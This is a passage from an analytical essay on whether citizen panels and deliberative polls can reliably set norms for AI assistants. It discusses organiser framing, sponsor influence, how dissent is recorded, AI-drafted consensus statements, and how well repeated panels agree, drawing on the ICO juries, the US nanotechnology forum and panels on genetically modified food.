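The poll also left developers to interpret views that seem to conflict, because participants did not have to write a joint report. After the discussions, 78% of Brazilian participants wanted developers to train chatbots to avoid romantic relationships, yet 64% thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any way they liked within the law. These figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of participants must have supported both. The two views may be compatible, but a developer would have to guess how, whereas members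 of a consensus conference would have had to work it out among themselves.

None of the 12 groups of proposals dealt with what a chatbot should do when it is unsure of a fact. The poll measured how many people understood hallucinations but included no question about what they wanted done about them.

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States took part in a second poll, the Industry-Wide Forum, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as making a purchase. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they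 preferred an agent to ask about the user's customs rather than infer them from location or language. The preferences for seeking approval and asking about customs could become model norms with little change. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so they don't show how many people the discussions persuaded.

The Stanford researchers planned another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies, but *Understanding AI Adoption*, a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab page about a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum. A seminar notice from the Freeman Spogli Institute, to which the lab belongs, refers to a completed "2026" forum but links to the account of the November 2025 one, so the notice is not evidence of a second set of results.

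The polls are not consensus conferences, and neither are the three lay panels in the strict sense. The People's Panel comes closest, with about a dozen members who presented their conclusions in public, but it discussed AI in general and followed a programme of events that others had planned. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes an exercise in Taiwan on AI and the reliability of information, but this was also a deliberative poll. Any account of what a consensus conference would conclude about an assistant's behaviour is therefore an inference from panels given a different task and polls that used a different method.

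### Who decides which questions are technical

Organisers influence a panel when they decide which questions its members are competent to answer. In *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, Levidow (2007) examined five public exercises on genetically modified crops in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain. He argues that organisers and funders repeatedly drew the line between lay and expert questions so that the dispute was about how to manage the technology's risks, not about the technology itself.

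His starkest case is a German exercise of 1991–92, which was not a lay panel. About 50 people, including regulators, farming associations and environmental groups, assessed crops that could survive weedkiller. A ministry that promoted biotechnology paid for it. The environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers would consider only the effects of the crops themselves. Under their rules, critics had to produce evidence of harm to justify a ban, and a lack of benefits would not count against approval. The environmental groups walked out before the exercise ended. Its coordinator replied that people who claim scientific support for their position must accept scientific judgement on the facts. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why the organisers excluded other methods of weed control.

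A public research council funded Britain's 1994 consensus conference, partly because it thought crops were "the least contentious" area of biotechnology. Panel members talked among themselves about who controlled the technology, but their report treated this mainly as a matter of safety rules and patents. In the British public debate of 2003, the organisers gave focus groups a range of conflicting views but removed the names of the sources, so participants couldn't consider whether a claim came from a company or a campaign group.

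Levidow is a critic of these exercises and relied largely on other people's accounts of them. His Danish case is also more encouraging than the rest. After the 1987 conference, parliament followed the panel's recommendation to exclude animals from a national programme of gene technology research. Still, the German and British examples show that organisers can restrict a panel's conclusions without telling it what to think.

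The organisers of the Belgian panel on AI left out any description of how AI works, on the grounds that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". The panel seems to have disagreed, since it wrote in its report that people need to know where the data comes from and how developers train a system. The omission may have done little harm for a question about jobs or taxes, but a panel on uncertainty would struggle to judge an assistant's guesses if nobody explained where they came from.

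In the worked example, the panel should decide both how the assistant expresses doubt and how confident it must be before it answers. A developer might want to leave the second decision to engineers, but it depends on how the benefit of a correct answer compares with the harm of a wrong one. Suppose that a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *h*, and "I don't know" is worth nothing either way. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its average value is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*).

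If a mistake about the year of a film does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the assistant should guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a mistake about a dose of medicine does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the assistant should guess only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Engineers can try to estimate the chance that an answer is right, but they have no special authority over how to value the benefit of a correct answer or the harm of a mistake. Real cases are more complicated, partly because someone who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. The panel can weigh that kind of harm at least as well as the engineers can, which is another reason to ask it.

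### When the developer pays

Companies have been the main sponsors of deliberation about how AI systems should behave. Meta held deliberative forums every year from 2022 to 2025, though not all were about AI. The latest was on AI wearables such as smart glasses (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Six companies, including Microsoft, PayPal and Cohere, took part in the poll on agents. In October 2025, the Stanford lab also organised a poll on regulation, in which 254 Americans discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*).

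There is a good case for letting a developer pay for the panel, because it can change the assistant and may take the answer more seriously if it has spent money on the question. But the developer would also supply at least one witness and own the system under discussion. If its engineer says that the model can't reliably detect its own uncertainty, the panel may have no way to check, because the company holds the test results. The panel may then recommend less than it wants, believing that more is impossible.

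A sponsor's interests can also affect the wording. In the chatbot poll, the proposals about past conversations gave the purpose as "to offer the best user experience". They did not mention another possible purpose, which is to keep people using the product for longer. The wording may have had little effect, since participants received arguments on both sides and most still rejected the version in which the user was not informed. Organisers could test this by giving half the participants a version that mentions no benefit.

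Participants tend to become more favourable to AI after these events. In the chatbot poll, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine percentage points in every country. Among the 60 Belgians, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and agreement that it threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian sponsor was a government, so company funding can't fully explain the change. People may have lost fears that had little basis, or they may have been influenced by several days with witnesses who liked the technology. Either way, a developer that wants a better reputation has a reason to pay for such an event, whatever it plans to do with the report.

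### Safeguards and their limits

An oversight panel is the most common protection. In the worked example, it would approve the charge, the background paper and the list of witnesses, and the developer would have no veto. The developer would also pay the whole budget at the start, so that it couldn't withdraw the money after seeing the sixth question.

Members of an oversight panel may have interests of their own. The Irish jury's oversight panel included the chief clinical information officer of the public health service, who knew the subject well but worked for an organisation that the proposed regulator would oversee. The Belgian committee had to promote the citizens' panel as well as supervise it, and people who have praised an event in public may be slow to report its faults. In the chatbot poll, the advisory committee checked the briefing materials and also provided many of the experts,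 so participants were less likely to hear a witness make an argument that the committee had overlooked. One of the groups that vetted the materials for the poll on agents had also joined the project as a partner, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced.

Opposing witnesses help most when they disagree about points relevant to the charge. An engineer and a campaigner may argue about whether assistants are good for society and never discuss how often the assistant under review is wrong. The organisers could give the independent researcher access to the model several weeks before the hearing, with a written guarantee that the developer can't suppress the findings. The panel would then have at least one set of figures that did not come from the sponsor.

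Published materials let outsiders check the background paper for bias and see who testified, but are less useful for discovering what the organisers left out. Davies records that the People's Panel said it had wanted to hear more about the power of technologists and the present harms of AI at the events it attended. The panel could name those subjects because they were already part of public debate. A lay panel is unlikely to ask for an internal test that it doesn't know exists, so the developer should have to publish a list of the relevant tests it has run, even if it keeps some details private.

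None of these measures prevents a developer from choosing only questions whose answers it is willing to accept. It might welcome a conference on how an assistant should express uncertainty but never commission one on whether an assistant should encourage people to keep talking. Joint sponsorship, as in the poll on agents, reduces the influence of any single company, but all six sponsors may want the public to be comfortable with agents. AI developers could pay into a common fund and let a board of outside governors, like the one in Denmark, choose the topics.

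## How a panel reaches agreement, and what agreement can hide

When the public hearing ends, the 14 members of a lay panel have about a day to turn their views into one report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* lists "closure determination", or how a group decides that a discussion is over, among the criteria for judging the format. This is worth checking because members may stop when they agree or when they run out of time, and the printed report can look the same either way.

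### From separate views to one text

Suppose the panel in the worked example divides its six questions among its members, so that two or three people draft each answer. The others see a finished paragraph and have to decide whether an objection is worth everyone's time, which gives the drafters an advantage.

The full panel then amends the draft. One group might write that the assistant "must never guess about medicines". A member objects that a guess could help someone far from a pharmacy, so the panel changes the wording to "should not normally guess". Another member asks what "normally" means, and the panel ends up with "should take particular care with questions about medicines". Each change wins over another member but removes some of the content. Everyone can accept the final wording, but it gives almost no guidance to an engineer who has to turn it into a rule.

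Vague wording can be honest when members agree on an aim but know that they lack the evidence to set a precise limit. The panel should then say that this is the reason, because readers can't otherwise tell a gap in the evidence from a disagreement that the panel has covered up.

Organisers differ on whether a panel may record dissent. Scheufele (2011), in *Modern Citizenship or Policy Dead End?*, a critique of public meetings about science, quotes the Danish Board of Technology's rule that members "must agree about the content of the final document". Health Canada's guide does not require a completely unanimous verdict. The Danish rule protects minorities during the discussion, since nobody can end an argument by outvoting them, but it also keeps their dissent out of the report, where readers might want to see it.

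Members of planning cells don't write a report together. They work in groups of five that change with each task, so factions and hierarchies have little time to form. The organisers then write a combined report, and citizens nominated by each cell approve the drafts. Hendriks found that these reports contain more numbers and fewer qualifications than the ones panels write themselves. Members never have to bargain over wording, but they also don't have to work out how their views fit together.

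### Three signatures under one sentence

Suppose the panel agrees on this sentence: "If the assistant is unsure of an answer that could affect someone's health, it should say so first." A nurse, a lorry driver and a teacher all sign it.

The nurse has seen patients come to harm after confident bad advice. The driver thinks adults have a right to know how good their information is and to decide what to do with it. The teacher would rather the assistant didn't answer health questions when it is uncertain, but expects the panel to reject anything stricter.

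The nurse and the driver agree on the conclusion for different reasons, while the teacher only tolerates it. These differences start to matter when a user writes, "I know you may be wrong, so skip the warnings." The driver would let the assistant skip them. The nurse would keep them wherever a mistake could be serious, and the teacher would say the panel should have been stricter. The sentence they signed doesn't cover this case, and it leaves out the reasons that might have helped a developer decide.

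A panel can't be expected to agree on all its reasons, and it probably doesn't need to. Political scientists use "metaconsensus" for a more modest kind of agreement, in which people agree on which considerations are relevant but may weigh them differently. Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, treat it as a key feature of good group reasoning. The nurse and the driver would reach it if each accepted that both harm to patients and freedom of choice count. A report that included both considerations and the members' different rankings of them would be more useful in a new case than the sentence alone.

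### Pressure, confident speakers and absent members

People can also agree for bad reasons. Neblo (2007) points out in *Change for the Better* that a change of opinion during deliberation does not by itself show that the deliberation worked well. If members change their minds because of social power or a wish to conform, the discussion may magnify existing inequalities.

Panel members may keep inconvenient facts to themselves. As a group moves towards a position, its members become more reluctant to mention information that might contradict it, according to a passage that Sunstein (2000) quotes in a law review article on deliberation. Having to finish a single text late at night could make this worse. Researchers disagree about whether the task makes members' opinions more extreme or more moderate, and Scheufele found no consistent evidence for either view.

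A related worry is group polarisation. If most members lean one way at the start, most of the arguments they hear will probably favour that side, and the group may move further in that direction. The effect is best known from discussions among like-minded people. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers that split roughly evenly between those reporting more polarisation after deliberation and those reporting less. A varied panel should be less prone to the effect, but people of different ages and occupations can still share the same opinions. If 11 of the 14 members already find an assistant's warnings tiresome, the other three start at a disadvantage.

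A few confident speakers may influence a panel more than the number of members who hold each view. Scheufele cites an analysis of an early American deliberative poll in which the five most outspoken members of each group made more than half of the comments, while the five quietest made less than 8%. The groups had 15 to 20 members, so if everyone had spoken equally, any five would have made between a quarter and a third of the comments. People who talk a lot aren't necessarily persuasive, and a good facilitator can reduce the imbalance. But in *A Semi-Revisionist Perspective on Citizen Forums*, Bächtiger and Arnold (2025) accept that mini-publics encourage reasoned discussion and still warn that disadvantaged and less confident members may fall silent. When a panel is drafting its conclusions, it is easy to mistake their silence for consent.

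The people most likely to object may not be on the panel. Of the 869 people first interviewed for that American poll, only 300 attended, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed away. The Danish Board looked for panel members who were open-minded about the topic and interested in debating it. This was sensible if the aim was a good discussion, but such people may agree more easily than the public would. Schweizer, Renn and Webler (2025), in *Conclusions and Outlook*, add that random selection can miss the most alienated people unless organisers work to reach and support them. For a panel on AI, those missed might include people who refuse to use an assistant.

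Members may also agree because they all started from the same description of the problem. Blok wanted organisers to leave the framing open, but Scheufele replies that no neutral framing exists and that people should hear several competing ones. For the panel on uncertainty, the background paper could describe a wrong guess as a safety problem, as a matter of honesty and as a trade-off for a quick answer, and let the members argue over which description fits.

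### Do people persuade each other or just fall into line?

If discussion mainly produced conformity, everyone would move towards the middle of the group, but those most in favour of a proposal at the start would still be most in favour at the end. Goyal and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2023 Stanford poll on chatbots and in a 2022 poll on safety in virtual worlds, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries.

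Their measure, Kendall's *τ*, compares every possible pair of participants. It is the share of pairs who stay in the same order on a question minus the share who swap:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

*τ* is 1 if everyone stays in the same order, even if the whole group has moved. It was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. Discussion therefore seems to have changed who agreed with whom, but the effect was small. On a typical question in 2023, *τ* was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34% of pairs swapped order among participants and 31% in the control group.

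Participants' answers also didn't always converge. They became more spread out on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, compared with 3% and 2% in the control groups. Pressure to conform can't easily explain this.

However, these results don't answer the criticism of consensus conferences. Participants in a deliberative poll have less reason to give in, because they don't sign a joint statement. The control group also received no briefing materials, so some of the reordering may come from reading and listening to experts. And people can change places out of confusion as well as in response to a good argument.

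To find out what changed people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues studied a third poll, in which 617 people connected with American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 of their statements for novelty, justification and support, with support scored from 0 (opposition) to 2 (agreement). When a group's average support was one point higher, its members' opinions moved about 1.6 points further toward agreement on an 11-point scale. Members who had said nothing on the subject also moved, by about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

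Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to reasons. They may be right, but a statement scored well on justification if it included examples or anecdotes, so a vivid story about one bad answer might have scored as well as a careful argument. The silent members whose views shifted may have listened and been convinced, or they may have followed the people who talked. This poll also had no control group, and some members may have changed their minds before they spoke.

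Veri and Niemeyer provide better evidence for facilitation. They compared 22 mini-publics with a total of 427 participants, who each rated a set of considerations and ranked the possible policies before and after the event. For each pair of participants, the researchers checked whether the two agreed about the policies to a similar degree as they agreed about the considerations. If they did, this suggests that the group's members share a way of reasoning from considerations to policies. This consistency rose significantly in 14 of the 22 cases and fell significantly in one.

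One combination associated with strong improvement was lay members, a long process, group-building exercises at the start, no vote and little direct influence on a decision. Short events with a vote and no such exercises did poorly. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote turned a discussion into a contest between fixed positions. A Danish conference, with its two preparatory weekends and no vote, looks more like the successful cases. But none of the 22 cases combined a vote with group-building, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from the vote. Dienel, who devised the planning cell, distrusted group-building exercises because he thought they gave organisers a chance to manipulate people.

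### What a developer needs to know about dissent

How much hidden disagreement matters depends on what the developer will do with the norm. If the norm will apply to everyone, as with a default that users can't switch off, the developer needs to know how many people object and why. Suppose 11 panel members want a warning at the start of every uncertain answer, and three object. Two find the warnings annoying. The third is blind and would have to listen to each warning before hearing the answer. A shorter warning might satisfy the first two, but the third has raised a problem that would affect other blind users too. A count of objections would not show this difference, and the panel's agreed text might not mention it.

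Panel members don't need to agree on a setting that each user can change, so the nurse and the driver can differ on how many warnings are best. The panel would still have to decide which options are safe to offer and which should be the default, since many users will never open the settings. A setting is also a poor solution when a mistake would harm someone other than the user.

The form of the report determines how much of this information survives.

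| Form of report | What the developer learns | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A single agreed text | Wording that every member accepted | Who accepted it reluctantly, and why |
| An agreed text with minority statements | The main objections, in the objectors' own words | Doubts of members who didn't want to stand out |
| A vote on each clause | How many members support each clause | Members' reasons, and whether the clauses fit together |

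A vote on each clause looks the most precise, but it can produce a report that nobody supports. Imagine a panel of 15 that votes on whether the assistant should:

1. always answer when someone asks
2. explain its doubts in full whenever it gives an uncertain answer
3. keep every reply to two sentences.

Five members support the first two proposals, five support the first and third, and five support the last two. Each group's position makes sense, because the first group accepts long replies, the second accepts unexplained guesses, and the third accepts that the assistant will sometimes decline to answer. Every proposal passes by ten votes to five. But no member supports all three, and an assistant can't follow them all if explaining a doubt takes more than two sentences. If the members had needed to write a joint text, they would probably have noticed this conflict.

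For a norm that applies to everyone, the best arrangement may be for the panel to agree on a text and then have each member fill in a private form. For each recommendation, members would say whether they support it, can live with it or object, and add a sentence explaining why. The organisers would publish the reasons without names, along with the totals, which would show whether an agreement was enthusiastic or grudging. They would also have to promise beforehand that the answers won't be used to remove anything from the report, or members might campaign for votes.

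### Letting a model write the draft

AI can now do some of the drafting. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that writes statements of common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts multiple group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. A round takes about 15 minutes.

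Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised drafts gave minority opinions more weight than that. This might be welcome in a report that should preserve dissent, but the panel ought to know about it. The participants never spoke to one another, so the experiment can't show what the system would do for a panel that has spent several days together.

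Some of the same researchers contributed to the 2026 review, which remains hopeful but lists serious problems. A system that seeks endorsement from large groups may produce short, bland statements, as a tired panel does. Its predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English, and participants could misstate their views to influence the result. The review also leaves open who should train and run such a system. It suggests that the model could write down both what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which would suit a lay panel well.

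If a developer's model drafts the panel's recommendation on how assistants should express doubt, the draft may stay close to the way the developer already trained the model to express it. Tired members may accept the draft because it reads well, and all 14 would then have signed the developer's existing policy. Using another company's model would help only a little, since developers train their models on similar material and towards similar aims.

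The panel could reduce the risk by writing its recommendations first and then using a model only to look for contradictions or missing objections. The organisers should publish the instructions they gave the model and every draft it produced, so that outsiders can see which sentences came from the panel.

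## Whether a second panel would reach the same conclusions

A panel of fourteen people may sincerely agree on every line of a report that another fourteen people would never have written, and a sponsor that pays for only one conference can't tell whether this has happened. Some disagreement between panels is unavoidable because panels are small, so it helps to work out how much disagreement chance alone would produce before looking at what real panels did.

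### What chance alone would do

Suppose that 60% of a population favours a rule. Organisers pick 15 people at random, and these people vote without discussing it. The rule passes if at least eight of them support it. If *p* is the share of the population in favour, the probability *m* that a panel has a majority for the rule comes from the binomial distribution:

*m* = Σ C(15, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 8 to *k* = 15

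Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 15. Two panels disagree if one has a majority for the rule and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). When *p* is 0.6, *m* is about 0.787, so the probability is 2 × 0.787 × 0.213, or about one in three.

| Support in the population | Chance that a panel of 15 has a majority in favour | Chance that two panels disagree |
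|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% | 45% |
| 60% | 79% | 34% |
| 70% | 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 0.8% |

One small panel is therefore a good guide when the public leans heavily to one side and a poor guide when the public is closely divided. We can't tell from a single vote which is the case, because a ten-to-five result is almost as likely when 75% of the population supports the rule as when 60% does.

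Unlike the panels in this model, real panels are made up of volunteers. If volunteers differ from everyone else, two panels can agree with each other and still misrepresent public opinion. For example, if only 45% of the population favours a rule but 70% of the people who reply to recruitment letters do, two panels of volunteers would agree about nine times in ten, nearly always in favour of the rule, which most of the public opposes. Quotas for age and education also make panels more alike than random draws would be.

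Discussion may bring two panels closer together if both hear the same facts. But it could also drive them apart if the majority on each panel tends to sway the rest. A panel that starts nine to six in favour of a norm and another that starts nine to six against it could then finish with confident reports that contradict each other.

The arithmetic is even less useful because the panel has to agree. Even when 80% of the population supports a rule, only about 3.5% of random panels would be unanimous at the start. A typical panel would include three opponents, and the final wording would depend on what they wanted in return for their consent. Panels would also differ in whether they included people with rare experiences. If one person in twenty uses a screen reader, a panel of 15 has a 54% chance of including at least one. About half the time, only one of two panels would include somebody who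 could explain what spoken warnings are like. Both panels might support warnings, but probably only the one with a screen reader user would ask for short ones.

### Six panels on human enhancement

In March 2008, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran a version of the consensus conference, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, at six American universities at once. It covered nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, and related technologies that might enhance human abilities. The background paper described, for example, a brain implant that would give its owner information during sleep.

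Seventy-four people took part at six sites, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California. They all received the same 61-page paper. Each group met in person for a weekend, joined the other groups for nine two-hour online sessions, and then met in person for a second weekend. Each group wrote its own report, and nobody tried to merge the six. In *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008) counted how many of the reports raised each theme.

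| Sites | Themes in their reports |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | Effective regulation; public information and debate |
| 5 of 6 | Fair access; funding for treatment of disease before enhancement; safety monitoring and international standards; public and private investment to maximise the benefits |
| 4 of 6 | A formal role for ethics; privacy; the role of health insurance |
| 3 of 6 | Military or terrorist use; damage to the environment; civil liberties and the right to refuse enhancement |

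Based on these counts, a theme raised in one report had a 73% chance of appearing in another report picked at random. That is impressive for panels of about a dozen people, but it probably overstates agreement, because the list includes no themes that only one or two sites raised, and it would be surprising if no such themes existed.

The broad headings also hide differences. All six panels were worried about regulation, but some wanted a new agency and others wanted to strengthen the existing regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Anyone drafting a law would consider that a disagreement. Four panels asked whether insurers should have to pay for enhancements, but raising the same question is a weaker form of agreement than answering it the same way.

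The panels were not independent either. During the 18 hours online, members heard what people at the other sites cared about and questioned the same five experts. If someone in Colorado brought up privacy, panels in Georgia and Wisconsin could have put it in their own reports. We can't tell from the reports how often this happened. The six reports therefore provide less evidence than six separate conferences would have.

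All the sites also recruited through advertisements, and only 9% of the members were Republicans, compared with 27% of the American public. The shortage of Republicans could matter a good deal when the panels agree on more regulation. Hamlett and colleagues call the result "a truly national, informed, deliberative public assessment", which seems too strong for a group with so few Republicans.

### How opinions moved at the six sites

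Members answered questionnaires before and after the forum, and their answers to two questions shifted in opposite directions. The share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% to 66%, which suggests a move towards caution. But on the other question, the share who said that benefits outweighed risks doubled from 23% to 46%, while the share who thought the opposite rose from 6% to 28%. Both could rise because this question had a "no opinion" option, which 55% chose at the start and only 3% at the end.

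Anyone comparing a second forum with this one could therefore report growing caution or growing enthusiasm, depending on which question they chose. Other answers suggest that members were both cautious and enthusiastic. The share with some worries rose from 65% to 80%, while the share who were hopeful stayed at 98%.

Opinions about particular uses changed more consistently. Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, asked about five uses and found that opinion on each moved in the same direction at every site, except that the California panel became more favourable to drugs that would prevent prisoners from escaping, while the other panels became less favourable. Support for implants that would send information directly from one person's brain to another's fell from 31% to 11%, while support for implants that would detect disease early stayed at 89%.

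Cobb also looked for signs that members had followed the majority on their panel. If they had, each site's average opinion should have moved further towards the side on which it started, and the answers should have become less spread out. He tested this on three questions. On risks and benefits, only Arizona's average moved as predicted, and the spread narrowed only in Wisconsin. On worry, most sites' averages moved towards the opposite side. Hopefulness increased slightly at four of the six sites, as polarisation theory would predict, but none of those changes was statistically significant.

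It is also reassuring that about 81% of members endorsed almost every major point in their panel's report, while 16% objected to a few and 3% to many. But each site supplied only 6 to 14 answers to Cobb's comparisons, so Cobb could have missed a moderate amount of conformity. Cobb also warns that few members had strong opinions about enhancement before they arrived, and that a more contentious subject might produce more social pressure. A panel on AI assistants may be a harder case because it would probably include some people who use one every day and others who refuse to.

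His figures for each site also show that the panels moved closer together in how they weighed risks against benefits. On a scale from 1 (more risks) to 3 (more benefits), the six averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 before the forum and from 2.1 to 2.3 afterwards. Some of this convergence may not be real, because so many members had no opinion at first that the early averages probably rest on few answers. The online sessions may also explain some of it. The panels did not converge on worry, where the gap between the highest and lowest averages was 0.6 both before and after.

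Cobb doubts that the method is worth its cost. Members learned a lot, and their average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, but their knowledge did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. The forum also had no comparison group of people who only read the background paper, so nobody can say how much the meetings added. If reading alone would have changed opinions in the same way, a developer could send a good paper to a thousand people and get a cheaper, more repeatable answer. But the developer would lose the jointly written report, and with it any attempt to reconcile the public's different wishes.

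### Two juries and four decisions

Two British citizens' juries in February and March 2019 came closer to a clean test. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, commissioned them with a health research centre in Manchester. Both juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped design and run them, the first jury met in Coventry for five days and the second in Manchester the following week.

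Each jury had 18 members, and nobody sat on both. The juries had the same programme, materials, witnesses and two facilitators. The organisers matched each jury to the English population by age, sex, ethnicity and education, and also tried to match jurors' existing views on automated decisions to those in a national survey. This matching removed some of the differences between the juries that chance would otherwise have produced. Of the 36 jurors, 32 came through the same job website, so the two juries may have shared a bias.

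The jurors considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each, they chose between three imaginary systems. System A was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation of its decisions, System B was right 85% of the time and gave a partial one, and System C was right 95% of the time and gave none. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the combined votes.

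| Decision | Votes for System A (fully explained) | Votes for System B (partly explained) | Votes for System C (unexplained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Rehabilitation of offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly on every decision except job shortlisting. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, three chose C and one chose A. In Manchester, each system received six votes.

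A Fisher exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both juries came from populations with the same opinions. For the votes on System B, 14 of 18 against 6 of 18, the probability is about 0.02. But a gap could have appeared in any of the four decisions, and multiplying by four to correct for this raises the probability to about 0.07. The test also assumes that each juror votes independently, but the jurors had spent days talking to one another, and one persuasive person in Coventry could have changed several votes.

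So the difference may reflect chance or a single good speech rather than a difference in what people in Coventry and Manchester want. Whatever the cause, a sponsor that ran only the Coventry jury would have concluded that the public wanted a compromise when software screens job applicants, while one that ran only the Manchester jury would have concluded that the public had no preferred system.

The votes fit the arithmetic of small panels fairly well. In the two medical cases, 86% and 92% of jurors chose System C, and with support that high two juries should almost always agree. In the recruitment case, System B's overall share was only 56%, a level at which two juries would often disagree. In the offender case, no system won a majority, but the votes in the two cities were similar. A developer could learn from that too, because it suggests that the public is divided and that the split was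 not an accident of one jury.

The agreement about medicine is less conclusive than it looks, because both juries heard the same flawed evidence. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) acknowledges that the organisers may have overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and that they left out information about how robust the systems were. It adds that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false one. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported people after strokes. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders. A third jury with the same programme would probably also have chosen System C for kidneys, but that would not show what jurors would think after hearing better evidence.

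The most general conclusion held up best. Most jurors thought the importance of an explanation depended on the context, and none of the 36 wanted one in every case. The RSA, a British charity that works on social questions, ran its own citizens' juries on AI, where participants similarly feared that nobody would be able to explain hiring decisions. They also wanted human oversight in criminal justice and worried that AI would lack empathy in health care. The RSA juries had a different task, so their conclusions can't confirm the votes on the three systems, but they do suggest that the concern about hiring was not limited to juries run by one set of organisers.

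An earlier pair of juries shows that people can share reasons and still disagree about how much access to allow. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) asked two groups of 17 people from Greater Manchester whether researchers should be able to use health records with patients' names removed. Both groups heard the same five witnesses over three days. Of the 34 jurors, 33 supported such research and 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out. Both juries saw public benefit as a main reason for giving access, but the second was more cautious about sharing records and wanted patients to have more control. A health service that had convened only the second jury might have written stricter rules than if it had convened only the first, for much the same reasons.

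### Why panels on modified food lean towards caution

Genetically modified food allows a different comparison, because organisers in many countries have put it to lay panels without coordinating. *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) compares mini-publics in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, using consensus conferences where possible. The panels almost always recommended more caution than was common among the people who governed, whose outlook Dryzek and colleagues call "Promethean", meaning confident in what technology can do.

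One explanation is that the panels expressed a stable public judgement. Ordinary people would eat the food and bear any harm, while companies would take most of the profit, so informed citizens in any of these countries could reasonably ask for stricter rules than their governments preferred. If so, a panel in a seventh country would probably lean the same way, and a government could treat the result as a reliable finding about its citizens.

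The format itself could also produce caution. A panel that spends its preparatory weekends listing concerns will have many by the time it meets the witnesses. Asking for more research and tighter control is an easy compromise between members who like a technology and members who don't. The volunteers may already have been more worried about modified food than the rest of the public. Every panel that used the same method would share these influences, so agreement across six countries can't rule them out.

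Evidence from other subjects suggests that deliberation does not always make people more cautious. In the study of health records, 17 jurors became more willing to share data and two moved towards more control for patients. The British juries on AI chose a system that gave no explanations when they thought it would save lives. Participants in the Stanford poll on chatbots also became more favourable to AI. However, none of these was a consensus conference. The most similar exercise, the American forum on enhancement, left participants more opposed to most of the uses they considered and less supportive of public spending on research.

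Comparing the panel with elites also doesn't show whether the conference made it more cautious. A panel that is more cautious than ministers may be no more cautious than the rest of the population, in which case the ministers are the unusual group. To test this, researchers would need to put the same questions to a large random sample, and to another sample that had read the background paper but not attended a conference. If both gave answers close to the panel's, the format could not be the main cause of the panel's caution.

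For now, it seems most likely that the public was already widely concerned and that the format may well strengthen that concern. The panels' agreement is hard to put down to coincidence, because the countries had different political systems and organisers, but this doesn't show how cautious the public would be without the conference. Whatever the cause, the panels shared a general attitude rather than a set of rules. The Danish panel of 1999 wanted licences for modified food to expire after seven years. Another Danish panel might also have wanted strict licensing, but it probably wouldn't have chosen the same period.

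### Treating one poll as the public's considered view

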